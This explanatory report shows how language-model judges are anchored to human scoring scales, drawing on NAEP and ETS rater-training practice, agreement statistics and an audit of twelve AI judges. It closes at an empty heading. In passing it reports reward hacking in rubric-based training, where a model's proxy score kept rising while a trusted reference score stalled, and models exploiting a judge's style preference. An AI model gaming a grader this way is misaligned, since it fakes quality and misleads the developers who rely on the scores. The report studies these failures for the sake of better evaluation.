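# Anchoring AI judges to human scales with scored examples and rater training methods

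## Human scales, raters and AI judges

Testing organizations train people to score essays and other open answers so that a given score means the same thing whoever awards it. Language models now score student essays and the output of other language models, and developers use their scores as the reward when training new models. Anchoring a scoring model to a human scale means bringing its scores into agreement with those that trained people would give. The testing organizations' methods are an obvious starting point, and most of them rely on responses that experts have already scored.

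### Open answers and rubrics

A machine can mark a multiple-choice question by rule because the possible answers are fixed. The US National Center for Education Statistics scores most multiple-choice items this way in NAEP, its national assessment of American school students. Essays and spoken answers are open-ended, and such answers usually can't be sorted unambiguously into correct and incorrect, as McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2021) note in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, a manual from the Educational Testing Service (ETS, the American organization behind the TOEFL and GRE exams). Someone has to read each answer and rate the level of knowledge or skill in it. That judgment introduces error, and ETS's *Computer Reader Agreement for the GRE Writing Assessment* (2000) identifies the readers as a potential source of error in the scores.

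A rubric describes in writing what earns each score. ETS's *TOEFL iBT Test Independent Writing Rubrics*, for an older essay task, are a typical example. An essay at level 5 "is well organized and well developed", while an essay at level 4 "is generally well organized and well developed". The two descriptions of organization and development differ mainly in the word "generally". This wording ranks the levels but doesn't show how much development each one requires, so two careful raters can both understand it and still disagree about where level 4 ends and level 5 begins.

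More concrete rubric wording helps raters agree. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a rubric that originally asked for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details clearly supporting the argument. The revised version asked for the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this type improved rater agreement by up to 30%. For language model rubrics, the drafting instructions in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) likewise forbid vague words such as "good" and "high-quality" and ask for a clear pass/fail boundary on every criterion. But a rater who counts details no longer has to decide whether the explanation is thorough, even though the question may have been meant to test thoroughness. The Center for Assessment warns that a revised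 rubric must still reflect the purpose and rigor of the item.

An exemplar is a real response with an agreed score, shown to a rater or judge as an illustration. McCaffrey and colleagues describe exemplars as the critical link between the rubric, the task and the way raters apply the rubric to actual answers. An anchor set is a group of responses with trusted human scores that fixes what each point on the scale means. Testing organizations use the same kind of pre-scored material to train raters, test them before they start scoring and check them later.

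### AI judges and their two main uses

An AI judge is a language model that assigns scores or preferences to responses. Its prompt normally contains the task, the response and a rubric, and sometimes exemplars. A judge that marks each criterion as met or not met is called a verifier, and its rubric is a list of weighted criteria instead of a set of ordered levels.

The first main use of AI judges is evaluating AI systems. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes AI judging as the dominant approach to evaluation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of the AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, that Google shows with search results for medical questions. It used 41,180 criteria, 28,962 for content that an answer should include and 12,218 for content that it should avoid. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 assessed each criterion in a separate request. To check GPT-4.1's grading, the researchers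 compared its grades with 6,200 that physicians had given for HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose rubrics and grading instructions the study borrowed.

The second use is supplying rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model produces responses, a scorer rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. For mathematics and programming, the scorer can be a simple program that checks the final answer or runs tests, but advice and explanation can't be checked this way. For such hard-to-verify tasks, developers traditionally collected many human annotations and trained a separate model to output a single reward number. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes replacing that separate model with rubric-guided training data and a judge that evaluates in writing. The model being trained also acts as the judge.

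Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out how a verifier's marks become a reward. Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, with negative weights for undesirable properties, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the verifier finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

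Suppose a medical answer meets a criterion worth 5, misses one worth 3, and avoids an error with weight −2. Its reward is (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. If the verifier wrongly credits the missed criterion, the reward becomes 1.

A wrong mark distorts the reported result in an evaluation, and in training it also shapes the next version of the model, which learns to produce more of whatever earned the credit. *Judging the Judges* held the rubric fixed and varied only the judge, and the choice of judge meaningfully affected the trained models. *Rubricon* (2026) combined the two uses in a single experiment. It trained a small Qwen model with rewards from automatically generated rubrics, then used a verifier to score the trained model's answers against criteria that physicians had written.

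### Measuring agreement

Suppose that a trained person and two AI judges score the same five responses on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Response | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Strict judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Uneven judge | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Exact agreement is the share of responses that both raters score the same. It is 0% between the strict judge and the human. Adjacent agreement also counts scores one point apart, and it is 100% for the same pair.

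Pearson correlation, written $r$, is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. The strict judge's score rises by one whenever the human's does, so $r$ is exactly 1, even though none of the judge's scores are correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, warn that correlation measures association and can be high when absolute agreement is low.

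Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures agreement between two sets of ordered scores, corrects it for chance and penalizes large gaps most. On a scale with $n$ points,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(n-1)^2}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the observed share of responses with human score $i$ and judge score $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if each rater kept the same overall distribution of scores but the scores were paired at random. A two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. A value of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values are possible.

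The factor $(n-1)^2$ cancels, leaving the average squared gap in the real pairs divided by the average squared gap in random pairs. Every real gap between the human and the strict judge is one point, so the first average is 1. Pairing each of the five human scores with each of the judge's five scores gives 25 combinations, with an average squared gap of 5. QWK is therefore 1 − 1/5, or 0.8.

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses an approximation that shows where the lost 0.2 went:

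$$\kappa \approx r \cdot \frac{2\sigma_h\sigma_a}{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_a^2+(\mu_h-\mu_a)^2}$$

The symbols $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stand for the mean and standard deviation of the human scores ($h$) and the AI judge's scores ($a$). For the strict judge, both variances are 2 and the means differ by 1, so QWK is 1 × 4/5 = 0.8, and the whole loss comes from the difference in means. For the uneven judge, the means are equal and the fraction is 1, but the correlation is only 0.8, so QWK is again 0.8. Adding one point to every score would fully correct the strict judge. It would make the uneven judge worse, because that judge's mean already matches the human mean and its error is putting two pairs of responses in the wrong order.

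Both judges would meet a common criterion for accepting an automated essay scorer, a QWK of at least 0.70 with human scores, which Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena report in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*. They also show how much QWK depends on the scale. Two raters who score three essays 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 have a QWK of 0.50. If both raters give the third essay a 4 instead, QWK rises to 0.78, although they still disagree on the same two essays by the same amount. McCaffrey and colleagues add that shorter scales tend to lower QWK and raise exact agreement, and they decline to recommend one threshold for all tests. A QWK means little without the length of the scale, the spread of the scores and at least one other measure.

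For criteria with only two possible marks, QWK reduces to ordinary Cohen's kappa, which treats all disagreements alike. Many verifier studies instead report macro-F1, also called balanced F1. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of a rater's "met" marks that are correct with the share of truly met criteria that the rater marks as met. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

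### Severity, halo and drift

Agreement figures show how far two raters differ. Educational measurement also has names for the ways in which they differ.

Severity is a rater's systematic tendency to score above or below the reference scale. The strict judge in the example is one point too severe, and correlation does not measure this. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found AI judges whose correlations with human scores were similar but whose severity differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point essay scale.

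Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression influences the scores for separate qualities. For example, a rater who admires an essay's style may also score its evidence too high. Comparing total scores can miss halo because it shows up in how the separate scores relate to each other.

Drift is a change over time in how a rater or judge applies the scale. A person may grow more lenient over weeks of scoring, and an AI judge may change when its provider updates the model.

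### Two meanings of "calibration"

Testing organizations often use "calibration" to mean a practice round in which several raters score the same responses, compare their scores with the agreed ones and correct their reading of the rubric. CRESST, an American research center on assessment, describes one such round for a mathematics test. The scorers studied benchmark papers, then scored exemplars a few at a time and discussed them until each table agreed.

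Machine-learning papers also often use "calibration" to mean score mapping, in which a formula fitted on an anchor set converts a judge's scores to the human scale. Uto, for instance, calls a scorer calibrated when the mean and variance of its scores match those of the human scores.

A practice round is meant to change how the rater reads responses, while score mapping leaves the judge as it is and changes the scores afterwards. Mapping can add back the point the strict judge leaves off, but a formula that preserves the order of the scores cannot correct the uneven judge's rankings. So when someone reports that they "calibrated" a judge, it is unclear which kind of error they tried to correct. McCaffrey and colleagues record another use of the word, "calibration test", for what this report calls a qualification test, in which a rater must reach a fixed level of agreement on a pre-scored set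 before scoring for real.

### Human scores as the yardstick

Human scores contain errors, so an AI judge shouldn't be expected to match them completely. Its agreement with human scores is usually compared with the agreement between two trained people who score the same responses independently. NAEP routinely collects data on this human agreement. According to NCES's *Writing Interrater Agreement*, a second person scores 5% of the responses to writing items with many responses, and 25% for items with fewer.

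The reference point can greatly change how we interpret an AI judge's score. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians marking the same 911 items reached a balanced F1 of only 0.756 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.512. The study uses that F1 as its reference for AI judges. On a set of English cases, AI judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians, which is much closer to the physicians' agreement with one another, 0.728, than to a perfect 1.

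Agreement between human raters is a benchmark for an AI judge but not an upper limit. A judge no more accurate than a single rater can agree with the average of two raters more closely than they agree with each other, because averaging cancels some of the human error. Uto treats each human score as a true score plus random error and asks how well a perfect scorer, one that always gives the true score, would agree with the two-rater average. The highest attainable correlation is the square root of that average's reliability, meaning the share of its variance that comes from true differences between responses. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) has approximately the same limit. In one simulation on a scale from 0 to 10, with errors of about two points, the two raters reached a QWK of 0.68 with each other. A perfect scorer reached 0.89 against their average, and a scorer as error-prone as one human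 was estimated to reach 0.75.

McCaffrey and colleagues raise a more serious objection to using human–human agreement as the only yardstick. If a testing organization assigns responses to human raters at random, differences between two raters reflect their individual quirks and are related to test takers' characteristics only by chance. Differences between a human and a machine include such quirks but may also vary systematically with those characteristics. A judge could match human–human agreement overall and still consistently favor one style of answer. That may do little harm in a sample of ordinary responses, where the style is rare, but it matters much more once writers or models start using the style to exploit the preference.

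Across the studies that Li and colleagues gathered, the reported agreement between AI judges and people ranged from a QWK of 0.00 to 0.97. One question is which of the testing organizations' practices raise this agreement, and by how much.

The other question is which gains in agreement last on optimized inputs, meaning responses that someone has selected, trained or written to raise the judge's score. Mahmoud and colleagues separate the proxy score, which training optimizes, from a more trusted reference score used only for checking. With a weak verifier, they found that the proxy score kept rising after the reference score had leveled off.

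## How testing organizations train and check human raters

NAEP depends on many raters applying the same standard. According to NCES, 128 raters scored about 2.06 million answers to its mathematics questions between April 11 and May 18, 2022, roughly 16,000 each. NAEP also reuses questions from earlier assessments to track whether students are improving, so a score of 3 in 2022 had to mean the same as a 3 on the same question in 2019.

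NCES describes its procedures in short technical pages. Many date from 2005 to 2009, and some of the figures changed from one version to the next. The 2021 ETS manual by McCaffrey and colleagues presents similar steps as recommendations for each testing program to adapt to its own purposes and budget. It illustrates them with two fictitious programs, a writing test for applicants to professional schools and a social studies test for schoolchildren. The numbers from those programs are examples of a reasonable arrangement and don't come from real scoring.

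### From a new question to a training packet

The developers who write a NAEP question also draft its scoring guide, NAEP's name for a rubric. According to NCES, each guide is specific to one question except on the writing assessment, where raters use a more general six-point guide.

NCES's *NAEP Item Scoring Process* (November 2005) describes several rounds of review before a question reaches a national sample of students. The reviewers include state testing officials, the board that sets NAEP policy, and a standing committee of educators, subject specialists and curriculum experts. At this stage they are mostly predicting how students will answer.

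A pilot test then supplies about 500 real answers per question. The committee checks the guide against some of these answers to see whether it distinguishes correctly between levels of performance. NCES's *Score the Assessment* (February 2022) describes the purpose of pilot scoring as finding mismatches between what NCES expected, how students understood the question and what they wrote. For example, a guide might give full credit for two causes of a war, but some students will give the same cause twice in different words, and others will describe consequences instead. The guide has to specify how raters should score both kinds of answer.

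Scoring staff print a sample of 200 answers to each question. NCES selects three kinds of material from this sample: anchor papers, which are NAEP's exemplars; practice sets, which raters score during training; and qualifying sets, which test whether raters are ready. The standing committee reviews this material before training begins and uses it to refine the guide again.

In the 2005 account, mathematics and reading questions then went through a second trial, with about 2,500 answers to each question, a year before their first use in a full assessment. NCES finalized the scoring guide and training packet for these two subjects at the second trial, and for other subjects at the first full assessment. It rarely changed a guide afterwards, because a change could alter what a score meant and spoil comparisons with earlier years. When raters met a new type of answer in a later year, staff added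 a note on how the existing guide applied to it.

NCES's *National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) 2026* (2025), a request for government clearance to run the latest assessment, describes the same main sequence of committee review, a pilot test, a second committee review and the reuse of questions in future years. It also describes trying some questions on small groups of students before the pilot, especially questions with new formats or difficult content.

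### Choosing exemplars

A badly chosen exemplar can mislead raters. McCaffrey and colleagues therefore recommend choosing exemplars from as many responses as possible and set several requirements for the final selection.

The exemplars should cover every point on the scale. A rater who has seen examples of a 3 and a 5 but not a 4 has to work out the boundaries of level 4 from the rubric alone, which is often too vague. The exemplars at each point should also vary in approach, vocabulary, grammar and length. If every essay with the top score is long, raters may start to treat length as part of the standard. For spoken tests, the manual recommends including a range of accents and speaking speeds and reflecting the backgrounds of test takers as far as possible.

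Raters also need exemplars of atypical responses, such as answers that are off topic or impossible to score. Ordinary examples don't cover these, so each rater would have to invent a rule. The exemplars show raters how to score such a response or when to pass it to a more expert rater. They can also prepare raters for the separate problem of answers written to exploit the scoring.

Finally, each exemplar needs a score that several content experts agree on. McCaffrey and colleagues want these experts to be test developers or senior raters who have consistently met performance standards, and they ask testing programs to record the experts' names and qualifications. Agreement matters because the score will serve as the correct answer in later training and testing. If half the experts would give an essay a 3 and the other half a 4, a rater who gives it a 4 may fail a check for a defensible judgment.

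A consensus score can still prove wrong or unclear after many raters have used it. In the fictitious writing program, staff review the statistics for every exemplar each quarter. They flag a response if fewer than 60% of raters match its consensus score exactly, or if at least 3% of the ratings are discrepant. A content expert then rereads it. If the consensus score is wrong, staff replace it. If the response falls too close to the boundary between two scores, they can turn it into a training example with a written explanation. The manual also recommends retiring exemplars that no longer resemble current responses because test takers have changed how they answer.

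### Training one question at a time

NCES's *Training for Scoring of NAEP Items* (November 2022) describes how NAEP trains its scoring staff in order of responsibility. Trainers start first, scoring supervisors join them later, and raters arrive on the first day of scoring. Supervisors practice every role, including rater, on an actual NAEP question. A team usually has 10 to 12 raters, one supervisor and one trainer.

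The team trains on one question, scores all the answers to it, and then moves on to the next. Raters have only one scoring guide to keep in mind at a time, so they are less likely to confuse its requirements with those of another.

NCES's *Training Packets*, from October 2008, describes the order of a training session. Each rater receives the question, any accompanying reading passage or graph, the scoring guide, the anchor papers, and the practice and qualifying sets. The trainer reads the question aloud, then reads the description of each score level. Next, the team studies the anchor papers, which include notes explaining their scores. These notes help because a score alone doesn't show which feature of an answer earned it.

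Next, raters score the papers in the practice sets themselves and then discuss them with the trainer. This is meant to catch misreadings of the guide that a rater might not notice while studying examples that already have scores. A rater may follow the explanation of an anchor paper and still apply the guide differently to a new answer.

Two raters who ask about the same borderline case on different days may get different rulings. To prevent this, trainers and supervisors keep notes on every scoring decision. Trainers also display the decisions on wall charts, and supervisors make sure that raters write them down. NCES reviews the record before it scores the question again.

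Both organizations also train raters about bias. McCaffrey and colleagues recommend that raters identify their own sources of bias and learn to keep them out of their scores. They consider this especially important when a response reveals something about the person who gave it, as voice recordings and videos often do.

### The qualification test

NAEP raters must pass a qualification test before they score extended questions or some of the more complex short questions. Extended questions typically have four or more possible scores. NCES's *Qualifying Sets* (December 2008) describes two sets of 10 to 12 papers, arranged in random order. The papers cover the range of scores and include common types of answer. In some subjects, they also include different levels within one score, such as a high 2 and a low 2, to test whether raters know the boundaries between scores.

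To qualify, a rater must match the experts' scores exactly on 90% of papers for a 2-point question, 80% for a 3-point question and 70% for a question with 4 to 6 points. The thresholds are lower for longer scales because raters can disagree in more ways. A rater guessing at random would match half the scores on a 2-point question and about a sixth on a 6-point question.

Because the test counts only exact matches, a rater who is consistently one point too severe would fail it. The percentage doesn't show whether a rater failed because of severity or erratic scoring, so the trainer has to look at the individual scores to decide what help the rater needs.

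The test is also short, so luck affects the result. Suppose the two sets contain 20 papers in total, each paper is an independent trial, and a rater must match the experts' scores on at least 14 to pass. A rater who would match the experts on 60% of papers in the long run has about a 25% chance of passing. A rater who would match them on 80% has about a 9% chance of failing. McCaffrey and colleagues recommend that testing programs estimate how accurate and consistent their pass/fail decisions are, and check that different versions of the test are equally difficult.

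NCES has changed the pass mark over time. The 2005 account gives a single minimum of 70%, and a rater who fell short could not score that question. NCES's *NAEP Scoring*, from June 2008, gives a single minimum of 80%. The December 2008 page introduced the separate percentages and gave trainers more discretion over raters who failed. Trainers could let them start on probation with closer monitoring, give them more training, or ask for their removal from the question or the project. That page is still on the NCES website, and NCES's newer overview, with data up to 2023, confirms that the standard still varies with the number of score levels.

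McCaffrey and colleagues note that some programs may require raters to pass a qualifying test before every scoring session rather than only once. Programs commonly allow a second attempt, and a rater who fails again may need retraining or have to leave the session. How often to repeat the test depends on the raters' experience and on what the scores will be used to decide.

### Checks during live scoring

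Once live scoring begins, NAEP's computer system shows raters one answer at a time, and they can't look up the student's other answers. This prevents a type of halo effect in which a strong answer to one question raises the score for the next. McCaffrey and colleagues recommend assigning responses to raters at random and limiting how many of one person's responses any rater scores. Otherwise, one severe rater could pull down a test taker's entire result.

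NAEP scores a sample of answers twice to check how consistently the team is scoring. According to NCES, this gives supervisors about 1,000 pairs of scores to compare in a large assessment and about 500 in a smaller one.

The acceptable level of agreement depends on the question. In its account of reliability statistics, which covers assessments up to 2022, NCES expects nearly 100% exact agreement on a simple 2-point mathematics question but accepts 60% on a complex 6-point writing question. Cohen's kappa should be above 0.7 for questions with 2 or 3 points and above 0.6 for those with 4 to 6. Lower figures lead to an investigation. Under the 2005 procedures, NAEP rescored the entire set of answers to a question if agreement was too low.

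Second scoring can't detect a misunderstanding of the guide that the whole team shares, because the raters will agree with each other and still be wrong. McCaffrey and colleagues warn that agreement between raters can't confirm that they are using the rubric as intended. Detecting a shared mistake requires comparing the raters' scores with expert judgment.

#### Calibration sets after breaks

NAEP repeats its practice rounds during live scoring to prevent drift. NCES's *Calibration*, from September 2008, calls for every rater to score the same set of about 10 to 20 papers after any sustained break, such as lunch, and whenever the trainer thinks it is necessary. The trainer reviews the results and goes over the scoring standards again if the team has moved away from them.

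An older version of the rule, described in NCES's *Calibration of Scoring Raters* (December 2007), used smaller sets of 5 to 10 responses after any break longer than 15 minutes. While checking live scores, the supervisor picked responses that raters had scored correctly and that seemed useful for keeping the team's scoring on track. For questions from earlier assessments, NAEP used old responses with their original scores.

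A trainer can also build a calibration set around a known problem. For example, if raters have begun to give too much credit to answers that merely repeat the question, the next set can include several such answers. The exercise then corrects that error and also refreshes the raters' understanding of the general standard.

#### Backreading by supervisors

In backreading, a supervisor reviews answers that a rater has already scored to check whether the rater applied the guide correctly. This can catch a rater's misunderstanding before it affects thousands of scores. NCES's *Backreading*, from December 2008, sets a target of at least 5% of all work each day, adjusted for question type and scoring speed. NCES's two overviews titled *NAEP Scoring*, an archived one from March 2009 and the newer one, both give about 5% of each rater's output.

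Supervisors first check raters who had trouble in training, asked many questions or did badly on the practice sets. They start early in the session, because waiting for second scores to accumulate would give errors more time to spread. If several raters need the same correction, the supervisor stops the scoring and retrains the group with examples of student work. Supervisors can also add useful answers they find during backreading to the training set.

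In ETS's version, backrating, a scoring leader scores the response and compares the result with the rater's score. McCaffrey and colleagues point out that the leader's score is one person's judgment, not a consensus. Backreading at NAEP has the same limitation, and the supervisor also sees the rater's score while assessing the answer. That may make the supervisor more likely to accept a score that is only slightly wrong.

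When a testing program finds that a rater is inaccurate, McCaffrey and colleagues suggest checking a sample of the scores the rater has already given or, if the program has the resources, discarding and replacing all of them. The rater may receive training on the particular weakness or have to stop scoring, temporarily or permanently.

### Validity responses

Raters know they are being tested during qualification tests and calibration sets, so they may take more care than usual. Validity responses avoid this problem because they are mixed in with the live responses. Each one already has a consensus score, so it directly measures the rater's accuracy. Validity responses can also reveal problems with a particular part of the scale, such as a rater who assigns low scores accurately but rarely gives the highest one.

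The two fictitious programs in the ETS manual use validity responses at different rates:

| | Writing test | Social studies test |
|---|---|---|
| Human scoring | Year-round | Three weeks a year |
| Validity responses | About every 20th response | Every 10th response |
| Raters per scoring leader | 12 | 6 |
| Review of the whole group's accuracy | Monthly | Daily |
| QWK with consensus scores | Usual range 0.78–0.85 | Flagged at a threshold of 0.80 |
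| QWK between raters | Usual range 0.73–0.83 | Flagged at a threshold of 0.75 |

The writing test has an experienced and stable group of raters, so lighter monitoring is enough. The social studies raters work only occasionally, and their program has less time to find and correct a problem before scoring ends. A rater who scored 200 responses in a day would see about 10 validity responses in the writing program and 20 in the social studies program. Even 20 responses give only a rough estimate of accuracy, so the manual recommends combining each rater's results over a longer period.

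Combining results across raters also helps distinguish a rater who needs help from a problem with the rubric or the exemplars. If most of the group confuses levels 3 and 4, the fault may lie in those materials, and the program can send everyone a new training set for that boundary. Staff in the writing program also investigate when the monthly figures fall outside their usual range or move in one direction for several months.

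### Rescoring old answers

Raters can pass all the checks described so far while the scale slowly changes from one assessment to the next. This year's raters might be consistent with each other and with their supervisors, yet a little more lenient than the raters of three years ago. Students would then appear to have improved when only the scoring had changed.

NAEP looks for this kind of drift through trend scoring, in which current raters score answers from a previous assessment. The answers haven't changed, so any overall change in their scores must come from the raters. Under the 2005 procedures, raters had to meet the trend criteria before scoring any of the current year's answers, and to keep meeting them as scoring continued.

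One criterion is exact agreement between the old and new scores. For assessments up to 2022, NCES expects this to be within 8 percent of the agreement between raters in the previous assessment for questions with 2 or 3 points, and within 10 percent for questions with 4 to 6. Another criterion concerns the average score. NCES's *t statistics*, from February 2009, defines a statistic for comparing the two averages:

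$$t = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D/\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the average difference between the scores (new minus old), $s_D$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $N$ is the number of answers with both scores. A value between −1.5 and 1.5 was acceptable. If the value fell outside that range, raters had to stop until the trainer and supervisor agreed on a remedy, usually retraining or more discussion of example answers.

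The two criteria detect different errors. Suppose current raters rescore 100 old answers and match the original score on 80 of them. If they have become more lenient and score the other 20 one point higher, the average rises by 0.2 and $t$ is about 5, so scoring stops. If they instead score 10 a point higher and 10 a point lower, exact agreement is still 80%, but $t$ is 0 because the differences cancel out and leave the average unchanged.

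NCES chose a narrow range for $t$, even though it estimated that, with a large number of answers, about 15% of comparisons would fail when they should have passed. An unnecessary pause takes some time, but undetected drift could distort the reported trend for the whole country.

The fictitious writing program in the ETS manual checks for drift once a year. It mixes 2,000 responses from the previous three years, including at least 25 at each score point, into the current ones, and raters can't tell which are old. Staff then group the old responses by original score and flag any group whose average has moved by more than 0.25, so they would not flag a uniform rise of 0.2.

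Checking each score point separately can show where on the scale the drift occurred, but the results can mislead. A response that originally received the maximum of 5 can only keep its score or lose points, so ordinary disagreement will lower that group's average even without drift. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) showed in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that the choice of old responses can also distort the overall figures for both exact agreement and the $t$ statistic.

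### Automated scoring in the 2026 assessment

NAEP's published scoring procedures mostly describe scoring by people. In January, Soldner and Muldoon (2026) announced in *What's on the Horizon for the 2026 Nation's Report Card* that the 2026 reading assessment would also use automated scoring. Scoring of the 2026 assessments was nearly complete by May, according to minutes from the National Assessment Governing Board (NAGB, 2026). NCES plans to release the reading and mathematics results in early 2027.

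Automated scoring still needs accurate human raters. According to McCaffrey and colleagues' 2021 manual, ETS built and evaluated all its automated scoring systems by how well they predicted human ratings. If the raters were too lenient, a system that predicted their ratings well would be too lenient too.

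## What an AI judge can get wrong about a human scale

A NAEP trainer can look at a rater's individual scores to tell whether the rater is severe or erratic. Published results for AI judges often don't give enough detail to tell the two apart. Of the 65 essay-scoring studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 38 reported QWK and another 22 gave only a correlation, and neither figure shows what kind of mistake the judge made.

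### Four errors behind one agreement figure

An AI judge can depart from a human scale in four ways. Its scores can be too high or too low overall, an error called severity. They can be too close together or too spread out. They can put responses in the wrong order. The judge can also fail to distinguish qualities that the rubric separates, an error called halo.

The earlier example of five responses had a strict judge and an uneven judge, each with a QWK of 0.8. Now add a narrow judge that may give half points. Where the human scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the narrow judge gives 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. Its mean and its order are both right, so its correlation with the human is 1, but each score is only half as far from the middle as it should be. The human variance is 2 and the judge's is 0.5, so Uto's formula gives

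$$\kappa = 1 \times \frac{2\sqrt{2 \times 0.5}}{2 + 0.5} = 0.8$$

Three judges with different faults have the same quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Doubling each score's distance from 4 would correct the judge whose scores are too close to 4, but it wouldn't help the other two.

The table shows how each error affects the usual measures when someone calculates them from total scores.

| Error | Exact agreement | Correlation | QWK | What isolates the error |
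|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong level | Falls | No change | Falls | Difference between the mean scores |
| Wrong spread | Falls | No change | Falls | Ratio of the standard deviations |
| Wrong order | Falls | Falls | Falls | Correlation |
| Halo, with correct totals | No change | No change | No change | Correlations among the separate scores |

A judge can also get a high exact-agreement score without assessing the responses. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared AI judges with human labels on nine sets of responses drawn from seven public benchmarks. On one set, made up of chatbot replies, a rule that ignored the reply matched the human label 60% of the time, while the best of the three language models they tested matched it 54.6% of the time. Most of the labels fell at the same few levels, so guessing the same label every time worked well.

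QWK corrects for this kind of luck, but the correction can make it misleadingly high or low when scores bunch together. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025), people and models scored 141 literature reviews on nine criteria. Both groups gave scores close to their own averages, so the study also reported how often two scores fell within a point of each other. This second measure showed that the models were consistently more than a point away from the human average on the use of connecting words, though they came much closer on grammar and vocabulary. A judge's severity can therefore differ from one criterion to the next.

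Halo is the hardest of the four errors to see. Suppose a person gives one essay 5 for style and 3 for evidence, and another essay 3 for style and 5 for evidence. A judge that gives both essays 4 for style and 4 for evidence matches the person's totals but misses that the first essay is stronger in style and the second in evidence.

Comparing the judge with people one quality at a time doesn't always reveal halo. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) asked models for a single overall score for second-language writing and compared it with human scores for particular qualities, such as logic. The overall score correlated strongly with the human scores, sometimes more strongly than the model's score for the same quality did. A good writer tends to do well on everything, so an overall impression predicts each separate score. The human scores may also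 contain halo.

### Twelve judges on the same essays

Sunkavalli designed an audit to measure these errors separately. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, which means fixing the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting the data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 2,377 essays, three times each. The prompt gave a rubric and asked for scores without written reasoning.

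Of these essays, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. ENEM awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies, in steps of 40, so the maximum score is 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had independently scored each essay. One model's provider withdrew it before the English scoring began, leaving 11 judges for those essays.

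On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe averaged 189 below, which is the 219-point range. That is about 44 points per competency, more than a full step on the scale. Correlations with the human scores stayed between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges. Five of them show how little the correlation reveals:

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation | QWK | Typical error |
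|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 165 |
| Qwen3-32B | −55 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 243 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which gives large gaps extra weight. Someone who chose a judge by correlation would pick Claude Opus 4.6, whose typical error was 51 points larger than Nova 2 Lite's. QWK also ranks Opus above Nova 2 Lite. Opus ranked the essays slightly better but scored them much too low.

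Across the four sets of ASAP essays, each set's two trained human raters differed in average score by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the most and least severe AI judges differed by 15% to 33%. This comparison is a little unfair because the extremes of 11 judges will lie further apart than two raters even if all are equally consistent, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'. All 11 judges also scored below the human average on all four sets.

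Other studies have also found AI judges more severe than human raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared two trained human raters with seven AI raters on 120 pieces of writing from 30 learners of Chinese. The human raters tended to give higher and more consistent scores. The sample was small, and some of the models were as old as ChatGPT-3.5. Rao and Callison-Burch tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and all three of their language models gave lower scores than the human raters on six of the seven response sets with ordered scales. AI judges are often severe, but not always. In Sunkavalli's audit, Llama 3.3 was lenient on the Portuguese essays and severe on the English ones.

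A judge's severity also depends on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the judges kept nearly the same order from lenient to severe, with a rank correlation of 0.89. For the English rubric, the correlation was only 0.56, below the study's preset standard of 0.8. An offset measured with one wording may therefore not hold for another.

#### Weak human scores

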